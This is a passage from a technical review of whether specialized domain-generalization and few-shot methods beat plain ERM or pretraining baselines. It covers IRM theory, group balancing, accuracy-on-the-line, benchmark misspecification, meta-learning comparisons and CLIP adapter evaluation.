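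Ye and colleagues compared ERM with 15 specialized methods, using DomainBed's search procedure for each. These are some of their accuracies on six of the seven datasets. Diversity shift dominates in the first three and correlation shift in the last three:

| Method | PACS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5 | 63.3 | 42.6 | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 |
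| RSC | 82.8 | 62.9 | 43.6 | 28.6 | 85.9 | 74.3 |
| MMD | 81.7 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 81.1 | 63.0 | 42.0 | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 |
| VREx | 81.8 | 63.5 | 40.7 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 |
| Group DRO | 80.4 | 63.2 | 36.8 | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 |

NICO contains photos of animals and vehicles in varying contexts. Ye and colleagues ranked the methods by giving each one a point for every dataset where it scored above ERM's margin of error and subtracting a point for every dataset where it scored below. No method finished ahead of ERM under both diversity shift and correlation shift. RSC, MMD and SagNet finished ahead under diversity shift and behind under correlation shift. Group DRO and VREx, which penalizes differences between the domains' losses, did the reverse.

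This ranking is cruder than it looks. MMD earns a ranking point on PACS for beating ERM by only 0.2 percentage points, because ERM's margin of error there rounds to zero. That cancels the ranking point MMD loses for trailing ERM by 4.3 percentage points on TerraIncognita. The contrast between the two kinds of shift comes mostly from Colored MNIST, where IRM leads ERM by 30 points. On CelebA and NICO together, IRM averages 0.3 points less than ERM, and no method beats ERM by more than 0.3 points on CelebA or 2.2 on NICO. Ye and colleagues also used target labels to select models on Colored MNIST and CelebA, and IRM's lead on Colored MNIST disappears when models are selected using validation data from the source domains.

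A specialized method can win under correlation shift without target labels. Li and colleagues pair images that share the misleading feature but have opposite labels, and report gains of up to 11 points over the best earlier method on versions of CelebA. They also found that large pretrained models help with diversity shift but not much with correlation shift, so better pretraining may not remove the need for such methods.

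### How many domains IRM needs

IRM was designed for correlation shift, so its failure to help on CelebA needs explaining. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyze a simple model of the data. The label $y$ is 1 or −1. Stable features $z_c$ relate to it in the same way in every domain, and unstable features $z_u$ do not:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\;\sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_u\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\;\sigma_e^2 I).$$

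Only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ change from domain to domain, and the model receives some function of all the features. The analysis allows unlimited data from each of the $M$ source domains. If the function is linear, and under mild conditions on the domains, the solution to the exact IRM problem uses only the stable features precisely when

$$M>d_u,$$

where $d_u$ is the number of unstable features. With fewer domains, some combination of unstable features looks stable.

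Suppose two unstable features have variance 1 and means (3, 1) in one source domain and (1, 3) in the other. Each feature alone predicts the label better in one domain than in the other, which would reveal that it is unstable. But their sum has mean 4 in both domains, so it passes IRM's test, and using it lowers the training loss. In a target domain with means (−2, −2), the sum points to the wrong label. A third source domain with means (1, 1) would reveal that the sum is unstable, because its mean there is 2.

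PACS has three source domains, and photos surely vary in more than three ways, so the condition fails for most image benchmarks. It is easier to meet for tabular data from dozens of hospitals if only a few measurements relate to the outcome differently across hospitals.

When the function is not linear, even many domains may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features on all but a tiny share of the training data. That share is at most

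$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{d_u}{8}\min\{\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2\}\Big)$$

for any chosen $\epsilon>1$. With 400 unstable features and $\epsilon=2$ it is about $2\times10^{-22}$, so no real dataset would reveal the difference, and IRM's penalty is practically zero. In a target domain far enough from all the sources, with the required distance growing with $\epsilon$, the same predictor behaves like ERM on almost every input. If the unstable features then point the other way, it does worse than guessing.

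This theorem proves that the bad predictor exists, but not that training finds it. It means IRM has no guarantee on new domains that differ from the training domains, but it doesn't determine whether IRM works in a given case. The construction also requires the source and target domains to occupy different regions of feature space, so it doesn't cover Colored MNIST, where the same colored digits appear in every domain with different labels.

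### Whether the penalty captures invariance

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a problem that arises even with two binary features. The penalty that developers use replaces IRM's original condition with a weaker one. Originally, whenever the model outputs a given value, the average label must be the same in every domain. With squared loss, the weaker condition is only that

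$$\mathbb E_e\big[(f(X)-Y)\,f(X)\big]=0\quad\text{in every source domain } e.$$

This is one equation per domain, and errors on some inputs can cancel errors on others.

In their example, a stable feature $X_1$ disagrees with the label 10% of the time everywhere. An unstable feature $X_2$ disagrees 20% of the time in one source domain and 25% in the other. When $X_2$ disagrees 90% of the time in the target, the original form of IRM has a loss of 0.18, ERM 0.28 and the weaker form 0.38. The weaker form relies on $X_2$ more than ERM does, and adding source domains doesn't help as long as $X_2$ disagrees less than 28% of the time in each. All three predictors still pick the label that $X_1$ indicates, so each is 90% accurate. They differ in confidence, which matters if someone acts on the predicted probabilities.

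The effect was milder in real networks. When Kamath and colleagues built a version of Colored MNIST with these numbers, ERM and practical IRM had about the same loss on the target, whereas IRM was clearly better on the original Colored MNIST.

Limited data cause further trouble. In another example, Kamath and colleagues changed the disagreement rates in three source domains by at most half a percentage point, as sampling noise might. A predictor that had to meet the weaker condition exactly then output zero for every input. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, therefore studied a version that needs to hold only approximately:

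$$\Big|\nabla_w R_e(w\cdot f)\big|_{w=1}\Big|\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every } e.$$

They asked how many examples each method needs to come close to the best predictor for unseen domains. If only the inputs change and $p(y\mid x)$ stays fixed, ERM and IRM approach the same solution and need similar amounts of data. If a misleading correlation comes from a hidden common cause or an effect of the label, ERM stays biased however much data it gets, while IRM can come close to the best predictor with a finite amount. Kamath and colleagues add that, on this analysis, IRM has an advantage only if the source domains overlap substantially. For example, a disease may lead doctors to insert a tube that is visible in scans, which makes the tube an effect of the label. This example fits the analysis if the hospitals use the tube at different rates and their scans are otherwise alike.

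*Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2024) similarly distinguishes causal structures for which ERM already learns features that work in every domain from those for which it does not. Methods compared only on the first type should perform equally well.

Mislabeled training data can also hurt ERM. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) proves that label noise makes ERM rely more on spurious correlations when data are limited. In the paper's synthetic tests, specialized methods resist this effect.

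### When no method has a better guarantee than ERM

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, prove a positive result for ERM. They treat domain generalization as a game. In each round an adversary presents a new domain, and the player chooses a model to keep the loss low. Each new domain reweights a fixed set of subgroups with densities $p_1,\dots,p_M$:

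$$q=\sum_{e=1}^{M}\lambda_e\,p_e,\qquad \sum_{e=1}^{M}\lambda_e=1.$$

If every weight $\lambda_e$ is at least zero, the new domain is a mixture of the old ones, which the paper calls interpolation. Extrapolation also allows limited negative weights. For example, if 80% of patients are elderly at one hospital and 60% at another, mixtures cover every share from 60% to 80%. A weight of 1.5 on the first hospital and −0.5 on the second gives a share of 90%.

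ERM, or a version with added noise, is minimax-optimal for both interpolation and extrapolation, meaning that no other strategy has a better guarantee against the worst adversary. This holds even though extrapolation is computationally much harder.

The result applies to a hospital with a new mix of familiar patients, but not to a scanner whose images are unlike any in training, because reweighting old images can't produce new ones. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) criticizes an online analysis of this kind for assuming unlimited data from each domain and restricting the adversary to combinations of fixed domains. The guarantee also concerns only the worst case, so ERM can be minimax-optimal and still lose to a method whose assumptions happen to fit the target.

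Augmentation can supply such assumptions. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) point out in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* that the background in a camera-trap photo is partly useful because it shows the habitat, which helps identify the species. A method that removes everything that varies between cameras would lose that information. They recommend randomizing only the misleading features, and prove in a linear model that this improves performance on new domains. For example, a developer could paste an animal onto a background from another camera in the same habitat. The improvement comes from knowing which features to randomize, and the training loss can stay the same.

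### Group labels, balanced data and the last layer

Specialized methods have a clearer record of beating standard training on subpopulation shift. The groups in this setting usually combine a label with a spurious attribute, such as water birds on land backgrounds in *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025).

Group DRO targets worst-group accuracy directly, but Sagawa and colleagues found that it did little for large networks without strong regularization. These networks can fit every training example, so the loss falls to nearly zero in all groups, and minimizing the worst group's loss is no different from minimizing the average. Heavier weight decay or shorter training leaves some groups with a noticeable loss, so group DRO can give them more weight. With that regularization, it improved worst-group accuracy by tens of points on some datasets.

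ERM does not use group labels, so this comparison changes the information as well as the objective. Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy*, gave ERM the same labels and used them only to balance the data, so that every group has equal weight in the average loss. A developer can either draw each group equally often or discard examples until every group is the size of the smallest. In Waterbirds, the smallest of the four groups has 56 photos, so discarding leaves 224 of 4,795. Drawing groups equally often keeps all the photos, but each of the 56 appears about 21 times as often as it would without balancing.

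Idrissi and colleagues found that these simple procedures performed nearly as well as group DRO and other specialized methods, trained faster and needed no extra hyperparameters. Group labels mattered more for choosing a model than for training it. Much of group DRO's lead over plain ERM therefore comes from the labels, and developers who have them should include balanced ERM as a baseline.

In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) changed even less. They trained a network with ordinary ERM on the unbalanced data, froze everything except the final layer, and fitted a new final layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. On Waterbirds and CelebA, this matched or beat more complicated methods.

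The result suggests that ERM often learns the features it needs but weights them badly. A frozen backbone cannot acquire new features, so it must already contain information about the bird. The original final layer gives the background a large weight because the background is a strong clue in the original data. A new layer trained on balanced data, where the background does not predict the label, can ignore it. Retraining the final layer will not help if the backbone never learned the relevant feature. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) proposes splitting a method's error into parts to show whether the features or the classifier on top of them caused a failure.

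The benefit of group labels depends on the problem. *Change is Hard* (Yang et al., 2023), which introduced the SubpopBench benchmark, tested 20 methods on 12 datasets. Existing methods improved worst-group accuracy for only some kinds of subpopulation shift, and improving it sometimes made other measures worse. Selecting models by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, worked surprisingly well.

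Recent work tries to find the groups automatically. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, started from a fully trained ERM model. That model classifies most Waterbirds photos by their background but memorizes the exceptions one by one, so small changes to those images flip its predictions more often. Kumar applied a fixed perturbation to every training image, treated the images whose predictions flipped as the likely minority, and rebalanced the data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, which is more than four-fifths of the gain from balancing with the true group labels (85.8%).

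Very small groups remain a problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that both group DRO and last-layer retraining were affected because a handful of examples is often too few to represent a group. Validation accuracy averaged over the groups was also too optimistic and was sometimes highest for the wrong settings. With two minority examples in the validation set, a search can find a model that gets both right by luck. If a typical candidate is right on 30% of such examples, it has a 9% chance of getting both right, and the chance that at least one of 20 independent candidates does so is about 85%.

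Unlabelled target data can help too. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports improvements over ERM of 38.9% on Waterbirds and 49.5% on CelebA with a method that uses a very small amount of such data. ERM had no access to these data, so they may account for part of the gain. But the data alone were not enough, since many rival methods had the same access and barely generalized, and some did worse than ERM. Methods that match overall feature distributions, such as DANN, can align backgrounds instead of birds.

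### Accuracy on the line

One empirical pattern helps to explain why ERM is so hard to beat when no such information is available. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, measured many models on source and target data and found that the two accuracies lie close to a straight line after a change of scale:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy})+b,$$

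where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It maps 50% to 0, 84.1% to 1 and 97.7% to 2. With $a=1$ and $b=-1$, a model with 84.1% source accuracy gets 50% on the target, and one with 97.7% gets 84.1%. All models lose accuracy, but they keep their order.

The pattern held across architectures, hyperparameters, training set sizes and training lengths. It appeared on variants of the photo datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on the satellite and camera-trap data in WILDS. It was weaker on some artificially corrupted images and on the WILDS tissue data.

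Where target accuracy rises linearly with source accuracy, a method can raise target accuracy in two ways. It can improve source accuracy, which moves models up along the line, as better backbones and careful tuning already do for ERM. Or it can move models above the line, so that they do better on the target than their source accuracy predicts. The linear relationship is also why training-domain validation works well on datasets such as Office-Home, where the model with the best source accuracy is close to the best on the target.

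A developer with unlabelled target data can check whether source accuracy predicts target accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) finds that when models' source and target accuracies lie on a line, so do the rates at which pairs of models agree on the two datasets. Measuring agreement requires no labels. If agreement on the target does not track agreement on the source, source accuracy is a poor guide to target accuracy.

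When a model does better on shifted data than its accuracy on ordinary data predicts, the gain may also be specific to one test set. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) evaluated language models on several shifted test sets per task. After removing the effect of accuracy on ordinary data, it found no consistent relation between results on different test sets. Results on the same two sets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another.

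Models with higher source accuracy can also do worse on the target. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy labels combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. For a linear classifier, they prove a lower bound on the target error that specifies when it happens.

### Whether the benchmarks can detect the problem

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that accuracy on the line counts against a benchmark. Researchers use these benchmarks to test whether a model relies on spurious features. If the shift makes those features misleading, a model that relies on them should gain accuracy on the source and lose it on the target. A strong upward line, where models with higher source accuracy also have higher target accuracy, indicates that this did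 not happen, so the benchmark can't distinguish models that rely on spurious features from those that don't.

Ignoring a spurious correlation improves accuracy in the target domain only if the correlation changes enough. Suppose shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time everywhere, and color does so 90% of the time in the source. If color is right 80% of the time in the target, a model that uses color is still more accurate in both domains than one that uses shape. The order reverses only if color's accuracy in the target falls below 75%. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier paper by Salaudeen and others, states the more general condition that the spurious correlation must reverse or become sufficiently weak.

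Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features, then checked the leading datasets. Most showed accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher accuracy in distribution also tended to have higher accuracy out of distribution. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes this work using the example of a model trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. If the test images come from another hospital that also treats patients before imaging them, looking for the tube still works, but the model would fail on the untreated patients it needs to find.

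One reply is that ERM is robust enough. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the view that a correlation which still holds across the whole target is not spurious. By that reasoning, if background predicts species at new camera sites, a model should use it. The linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy also holds on real camera-trap and satellite data, which nobody designed to produce it. For someone who cares about average accuracy on similar targets, ERM's success on such data is relevant evidence.

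Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues answer that averages hide failures. They trained between several hundred and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which target examples each one classified correctly. Their algorithm, OODSelect, searches for a subset of the target examples on which models with higher source accuracy do worse. It chooses the subset using some of the models and tests the pattern on others. These are the largest subsets they report with a correlation of −0.3 or lower:

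| Dataset | Examples in the subset | Share of the target data |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 55,000 | about 75% |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 25,000 | about 50% |
| Tissue images from one unseen hospital | 60,000 | about 40% |
| VLCS | 800 | 30% |
| TerraIncognita | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 over all the images and −0.60 on the selected subset. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets. It was near zero on the most frequently misclassified images, so general difficulty doesn't explain the reversal. The reversal also persisted, though less strongly, when the models used to choose the subset had different architectures from those used to test it.

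The reversal is systematic, but these results don't establish that spurious features cause it. Hospitals may label the same finding differently, and a model that learns the source hospital's labeling more accurately would then make more errors on some target images. The control for difficulty doesn't rule this out. The chosen X-rays also differ only modestly from the rest in the medical conditions recorded for them. For example, one group of disorders of the lung lining appears in 68% of them, compared with 61% of all target images.

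The size of the harm is also uncertain, because a correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. Those percentages match the sizes of the subsets in the table. A correlation of −0.3 means that better source models tend to do somewhat worse on those subsets, but the best source model could still have average accuracy there.

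Existing benchmark averages cannot settle the debate between ERM and specialized methods. If the two tie on a dataset where in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together strongly, ERM may be robust, or both models may rely on the same spurious feature. Distinguishing these explanations requires target data in which the suspected correlation no longer holds. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which changes who comes to a hospital and why.

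Specialized methods would not necessarily win on better benchmarks. On CelebA and NICO, where correlation shift dominates, none of the 15 methods that Ye and colleagues tested was far ahead of ERM. A model trained with IRM or CORAL can still depend on the same spurious feature as one trained with ERM.

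## Few-shot classification: plain pretraining against meta-learning

In few-shot learning, unlike domain generalization, the developer has a few labelled examples from the target. Here too, specialized methods no longer seemed far ahead of ordinary pretraining once researchers used the same network and augmentation for both.

The standard test consists of many small tasks called episodes. An N-way K-shot episode has N classes that were absent from training. The model receives K labelled images of each class, called the support set, and classifies other images of the same classes, called the query set. In a 5-way 1-shot episode with 16 query images per class, the model learns from five images and classifies 80. The reported score is an average over hundreds of episodes.

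Meta-learning also trains on such episodes. In each one, the algorithm draws a few base classes at random, splits some of their images into a support set and a query set, adapts the model to the support set, and updates the network to lower the loss on the query set. After tens of thousands of episodes, the network should be good at learning from small support sets.

MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) learns starting parameters $\theta$ that adapt quickly. In each episode it takes a few gradient steps on the support loss $L_S$. With one step of size $\alpha$, the adapted parameters are

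$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_S(\theta).$$

MAML then changes $\theta$, not $\theta'$, to lower the query loss $L_Q(\theta')$.

Prototypical networks need no gradient steps at test time. They average the features $f_\theta$ of each class's support images $S_c$ and compare a query image $x$ with these averages:

$$w_c=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{x'\in S_c}f_\theta(x'),\qquad p(y=c\mid x)=\frac{e^{-\|f_\theta(x)-w_c\|^2}}{\sum_{c'}e^{-\|f_\theta(x)-w_{c'}\|^2}}.$$

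Ordinary pretraining can use the same nearest-average rule. The difference lies in how the backbone learned its features.

### Equal backbones and a new dataset

In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (2019), Chen, Wang and colleagues re-implemented four meta-learning methods and compared them with a plain baseline. The baseline pretrains a network in the ordinary way, freezes it, and then trains a new linear classifier for 100 iterations on each test episode's support set.

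All methods used the same backbones, augmentation, optimizer and initial learning rate. No method got its own search over learning rates, so the comparison did not equalize tuning.

Much of meta-learning's earlier lead arose because the baseline was trained without data augmentation. On miniImageNet (64 base, 16 validation and 20 test classes), the published 5-shot accuracies with a four-layer network were 51.0% for the baseline and 63.2% for MAML. In the new implementation, they were 62.5% and 62.7%. Augmentation alone raised the baseline's accuracy by 8 points.

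The comparison with a larger network, ResNet-18, was less one-sided. CUB is a set of photos of 200 bird species, and the last column shows networks that trained on miniImageNet and then had to classify birds:

| Method | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot | CUB, 1-shot | CUB, 5-shot | miniImageNet to CUB, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 51.8 | 74.3 | 65.5 | 82.9 | 65.6 |
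| Prototypical networks | 54.2 | 73.7 | 73.0 | 86.6 | 62.0 |
| Matching networks | 52.9 | 68.9 | 73.5 | 84.5 | 53.1 |
| MAML | 49.6 | 65.7 | 68.4 | 83.5 | 51.3 |

Matching networks resemble prototypical networks but compare the query with each support image. The baseline beat every meta-learning method when the base classes were general objects and the new classes were birds. When both were birds and the model saw one image of each new class, the baseline trailed by up to 8 points with the better backbone, down from 15 with the four-layer network.

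The transfer result also depends on how much each method adapts at test time. MAML and matching networks both improved significantly on the birds when Chen, Wang and colleagues let MAML take 100 gradient steps and trained a new linear classifier on the features from matching networks. Meta-learning had therefore produced more useful features than the results in the last column suggest.

### One frozen classifier

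Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, made the baseline stronger, mainly by improving the last step:

1. Merge all the base classes into one dataset and train a 12-layer ResNet to tell them all apart.
2. Remove the final layer and freeze the rest.
3. In each episode, make five altered copies of every support image, compute their features and scale each feature vector to length 1.
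4. Fit a logistic regression to these vectors and use it to classify the query images.

They compared this with published scores, including those of MetaOptNet, a strong meta-learning method that fits a linear classifier in each training episode. TieredImageNet is a larger dataset whose base and test classes come from different broad categories.

| Method | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot | tieredImageNet, 1-shot | tieredImageNet, 5-shot |
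|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOptNet | 62.6 | 78.6 | 66.0 | 81.6 |
| Frozen classifier | 62.0 | 79.6 | 69.7 | 84.4 |
| Frozen classifier with self-distillation | 64.8 | 82.1 | 71.5 | 86.0 |

Self-distillation trains a new copy of the network to match both the labels and the first copy's predicted probabilities. A meta-learning method could also start from a distilled network, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. In that row, plain pretraining nearly ties with meta-learning on miniImageNet and clearly leads on tieredImageNet.

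The classification head matters as much as the backbone's training objective. With the same frozen network on miniImageNet, a nearest-neighbor rule scored 56.3% with one shot and 70.0% with five. Logistic regression scored 58.7% and 78.3%, and scaling the features raised its scores to 61.6% and 79.3%. A researcher who paired ordinary pretraining with the nearest-neighbor rule would have concluded that meta-learning was far ahead.

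*A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2019) fine-tunes the whole network in each episode instead of freezing it, and its "transductive" version also uses the unlabelled query images. The paper added tests with smaller backbones to answer the objection that a large backbone explained its results. A fair comparison with the transductive version must give the query images to the other methods too. Without the query images, fine-tuning a wide 28-layer ResNet reached 57.7% on miniImageNet with one shot, while Tian and colleagues got 61.1% by freezing a network of the same design.

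Merging the classes works because each image has the same label in every episode, so the network can learn all 64 classes at once. When Tian and colleagues trained a shared network with a separate head for each task, 1-shot accuracy fell from 62.0% to 58.5%. They limit their conclusion to few-shot classification and note that methods like MAML may still be preferable in other areas, such as reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Two tasks there may reward opposite actions in the same situation, in which case there is no single set of correct answers to pretrain on.

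### What further episodes add

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Baseline*, combined the two approaches by pretraining a network in the ordinary way and then training it further on episodes. At test time they assigned each query image to the class whose average feature vector had the highest cosine similarity to the image's own. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

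The extra episodes raised 1-shot accuracy on miniImageNet from 58.9% to 63.2%, and 5-shot accuracy from 77.8% to 79.3%. On tieredImageNet, 1-shot accuracy rose by 0.6 points and 5-shot accuracy didn't change. A better head might produce part of the miniImageNet gain, since logistic regression on a frozen network reached 62.0% for 1-shot and 79.6% for 5-shot. But the two studies' 12-layer ResNets differ in width, so comparing their scores doesn't establish this.

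Chen, Liu and colleagues also tested the network on episodes built from unseen images of the base classes. During episodic training, accuracy on these episodes kept rising while accuracy on new classes sometimes fell. Collecting more images did not prevent this, which suggests that the network was specializing in the base classes and not just memorizing their training images.

Skipping the ordinary pretraining made the trade-off plainer:

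| Training on miniImageNet | Base classes, 1-shot | New classes, 1-shot | Base classes, 5-shot | New classes, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, then episodes | 86.4 | 63.3 | 93.5 | 80.0 |
| Episodes only | 86.7 | 58.5 | 94.5 | 75.0 |

Training only on episodes was slightly better for the base classes and about 5 points worse for new ones. Episodic training should therefore help most when the new classes resemble the base classes. To check this, the researchers reshuffled tieredImageNet so that base and test classes came from the same broad categories. The 1-shot gain from episodic training rose from 0.8 to 2.8 points on the full dataset and from 1.5 to 4.2 on a smaller version. The bird results fit this pattern, because meta-learning did best when both training and testing used birds.

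### What the interval leaves out

Few-shot papers usually report a 95% confidence interval over episodes. Suppose accuracy varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 10 points, because some draws contain five similar dogs and others a dog, a bus and a piano. With 600 episodes the interval is

$$\pm1.96\times\frac{10}{\sqrt{600}}\approx\pm0.8\text{ points}.$$

The intervals that Chen, Wang and colleagues report for 600 episodes are about this wide.

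This interval covers only the sampling of episodes. It treats the trained network as fixed, so it leaves out the variation from retraining with a new seed. If retraining adds a standard deviation of 1 point, the interval for a single trained network should be about ±2.1 points. Testing on 10,000 episodes would shrink the sampling error to ±0.2 but leave the total near ±2.0. The interval also doesn't measure how accuracy would vary on other classes, since every miniImageNet test episode draws on the same 20.

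Comparing two methods on the same episodes removes much of the sampling noise. In this example, the interval for the difference between two methods is ±1.1 points with independent episodes and ±0.5 points with shared episodes, if the methods' scores have a correlation of 0.8. Retraining noise remains in both cases.

### When the validation set is larger than the training set

Hyperparameters are hard to choose in few-shot classification because a handful of labelled examples leaves few to set aside for validation. With a large validation set, the problem is no longer few-shot, since someone with five labelled examples for training and 500 for validation has 505 labelled examples and could train on most of them.

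In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) distinguish three settings that papers often mix up. In multi-distribution few-shot learning, the developer also has data from other tasks, such as miniImageNet's validation classes. In tuned few-shot learning, the developer has a few training examples and a large validation set from the same task. They argue that methods tuned this way should be compared with ordinary supervised learning on all of those labels. In true few-shot learning, the developer must use the few examples for both training and model selection.

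They tested how well selection works in the last situation. Language models had to complete facts, such as a person's birthplace, after a prompt containing five examples. Each of the 41 kinds of fact had up to 16 prompt wordings to choose from. One selection rule, cross-validation, predicted each example from the other four, and another predicted each example from those before it.

Across nine models, the chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt, which the researchers identified with held-out labels. Prompt selection closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For most models, the prompt chosen by cross-validation beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. Using up to 40 examples did not consistently improve the results.

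Fine-tuning had the same problem. ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on a set of eight language tasks, has two settings that its developers chose with validation data. Perez and colleagues tried 16 combinations of these settings with 32 training examples. The best combination averaged 77.2%, a random one 73.9% and the one chosen by cross-validation 73.0%. The last two scores are below those of two earlier methods, 74.1% and 76.8%. But the earlier methods may also have benefited from validation data, so the experiment shows that ADAPET's lead was unproven without showing that the older methods are better.

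Their remedy is to count every label that influenced any decision, including the choice of prompt or training objective. They also warn against borrowing hyperparameters that earlier work tuned on the same benchmark, because this indirectly uses the validation labels without counting them.

### CLIP adapters and the linear probe

The same issue affects methods that adapt CLIP with a few labelled images per class. Many of these methods, called adapters, add a small trainable part and a number that balances CLIP's original prediction against the new examples. In *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues (2023) found that the best settings for one dataset often failed on another, performing up to 21% worse than a simple linear probe.

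Their probe differs from the usual one in its starting point. A linear classifier has one weight vector per class, and they set each vector to CLIP's representation of the class name instead of random numbers. They also rescaled the vectors to length 1 after every update, kept CLIP's own scaling of the similarities, and used augmentation. Every method then ran with settings fixed across 11 datasets:

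| Method | 1 shot | 4 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| Linear probe, random start | 30.4 | 51.7 | 67.5 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 58.4 | 66.2 | 73.4 |
| TIP-Adapter, fine-tuned | 60.3 | 65.3 | 71.4 |
| TaskRes | 61.4 | 68.4 | 74.4 |
| Linear probe, class-name start | 61.3 | 68.0 | 74.4 |
| CLAP | 62.8 | 69.1 | 74.6 |

Against the randomly started probe, every adapter looks like a large advance. Against the better probe, most of them lose and TaskRes roughly ties. CLAP, the researchers' own method, adds a penalty that keeps each class's weights near their starting point:

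$$\min_{w}\;\text{classification loss}+\sum_c\lambda_c\,\|w_c-t_c\|^2,$$

where $t_c$ is CLIP's representation of the class name. The weight $\lambda_c$ is the average probability that unadapted CLIP gives to the correct label on that class's support images, so setting it requires no validation data.

Specialized methods can still beat a plain probe when the comparison counts validation labels fairly. In one test, the specialized methods used up to four images per class for validation, while the probe added those images to its training set. With one training shot, the probe scored 64.9% and the best specialized method scored 64.7%. With 16 shots, a method that fine-tunes part of CLIP scored 77.1% and the probe scored 75.0%.

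CLAP's penalty helped most under distribution shift. With a vision transformer adapted to ordinary ImageNet photos, the plain probe averaged 53.7% accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet, compared with 57.2% for unadapted CLIP and 60.0% for CLAP. Adaptation can therefore lower accuracy under shift, which gives developers who expect one a reason to compare any adapted model with the original.

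Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, asked how good one family of methods could be with perfect tuning. These methods represent each class by a blend of its text representation $t_c$ and the average $\hat\mu_c$ of its labelled images:

$$p_c(\lambda)=\lambda\hat\mu_c+(1-\lambda)t_c.$$

Even when the researchers chose $\lambda$ using the test labels, CLAP beat the blend by 1.9 points on average, and LP++, another validation-free linear probe, beat it by 1.5. Better tuning of $\lambda$ therefore could not close the gap. The researchers built these blends themselves, so the result applies to this formula and not to every related published method.

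The $\lambda$ that minimizes the error in estimating the true class average scored 8.5 points below the best $\lambda$, which weakens the common argument that blending helps by making this estimate more accurate. About 78% of the squared distance between text and image representations was an offset shared by all classes. This offset makes the text look like a poor estimate of the class average, but it hardly changes which class is closest.

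Choosing $\lambda$ by leave-one-out, which predicts each labelled image from the others, came within 0.9 points of tuning it on the test set. Cross-validation failed with prompts, but there it had only five labelled examples, while four shots of 101 kinds of food give 404. Choosing one number for fixed features is probably also easier than choosing among prompts with erratic effects.

### Fine-tuning when cross-validation fails

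Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, found cross-validation unreliable for fine-tuning whole networks. In ten 1-shot tasks from one set of satellite images, the best learning rate for the backbone varied 25-fold. They instead fine-tune a model with each setting in a small grid and average the models' outputs. On the satellite images, the models from nine settings scored between 42.5% and 71.0%, and averaging their outputs gave 70.2%. The grid still needs a sensible center, which they found on a separate dataset.

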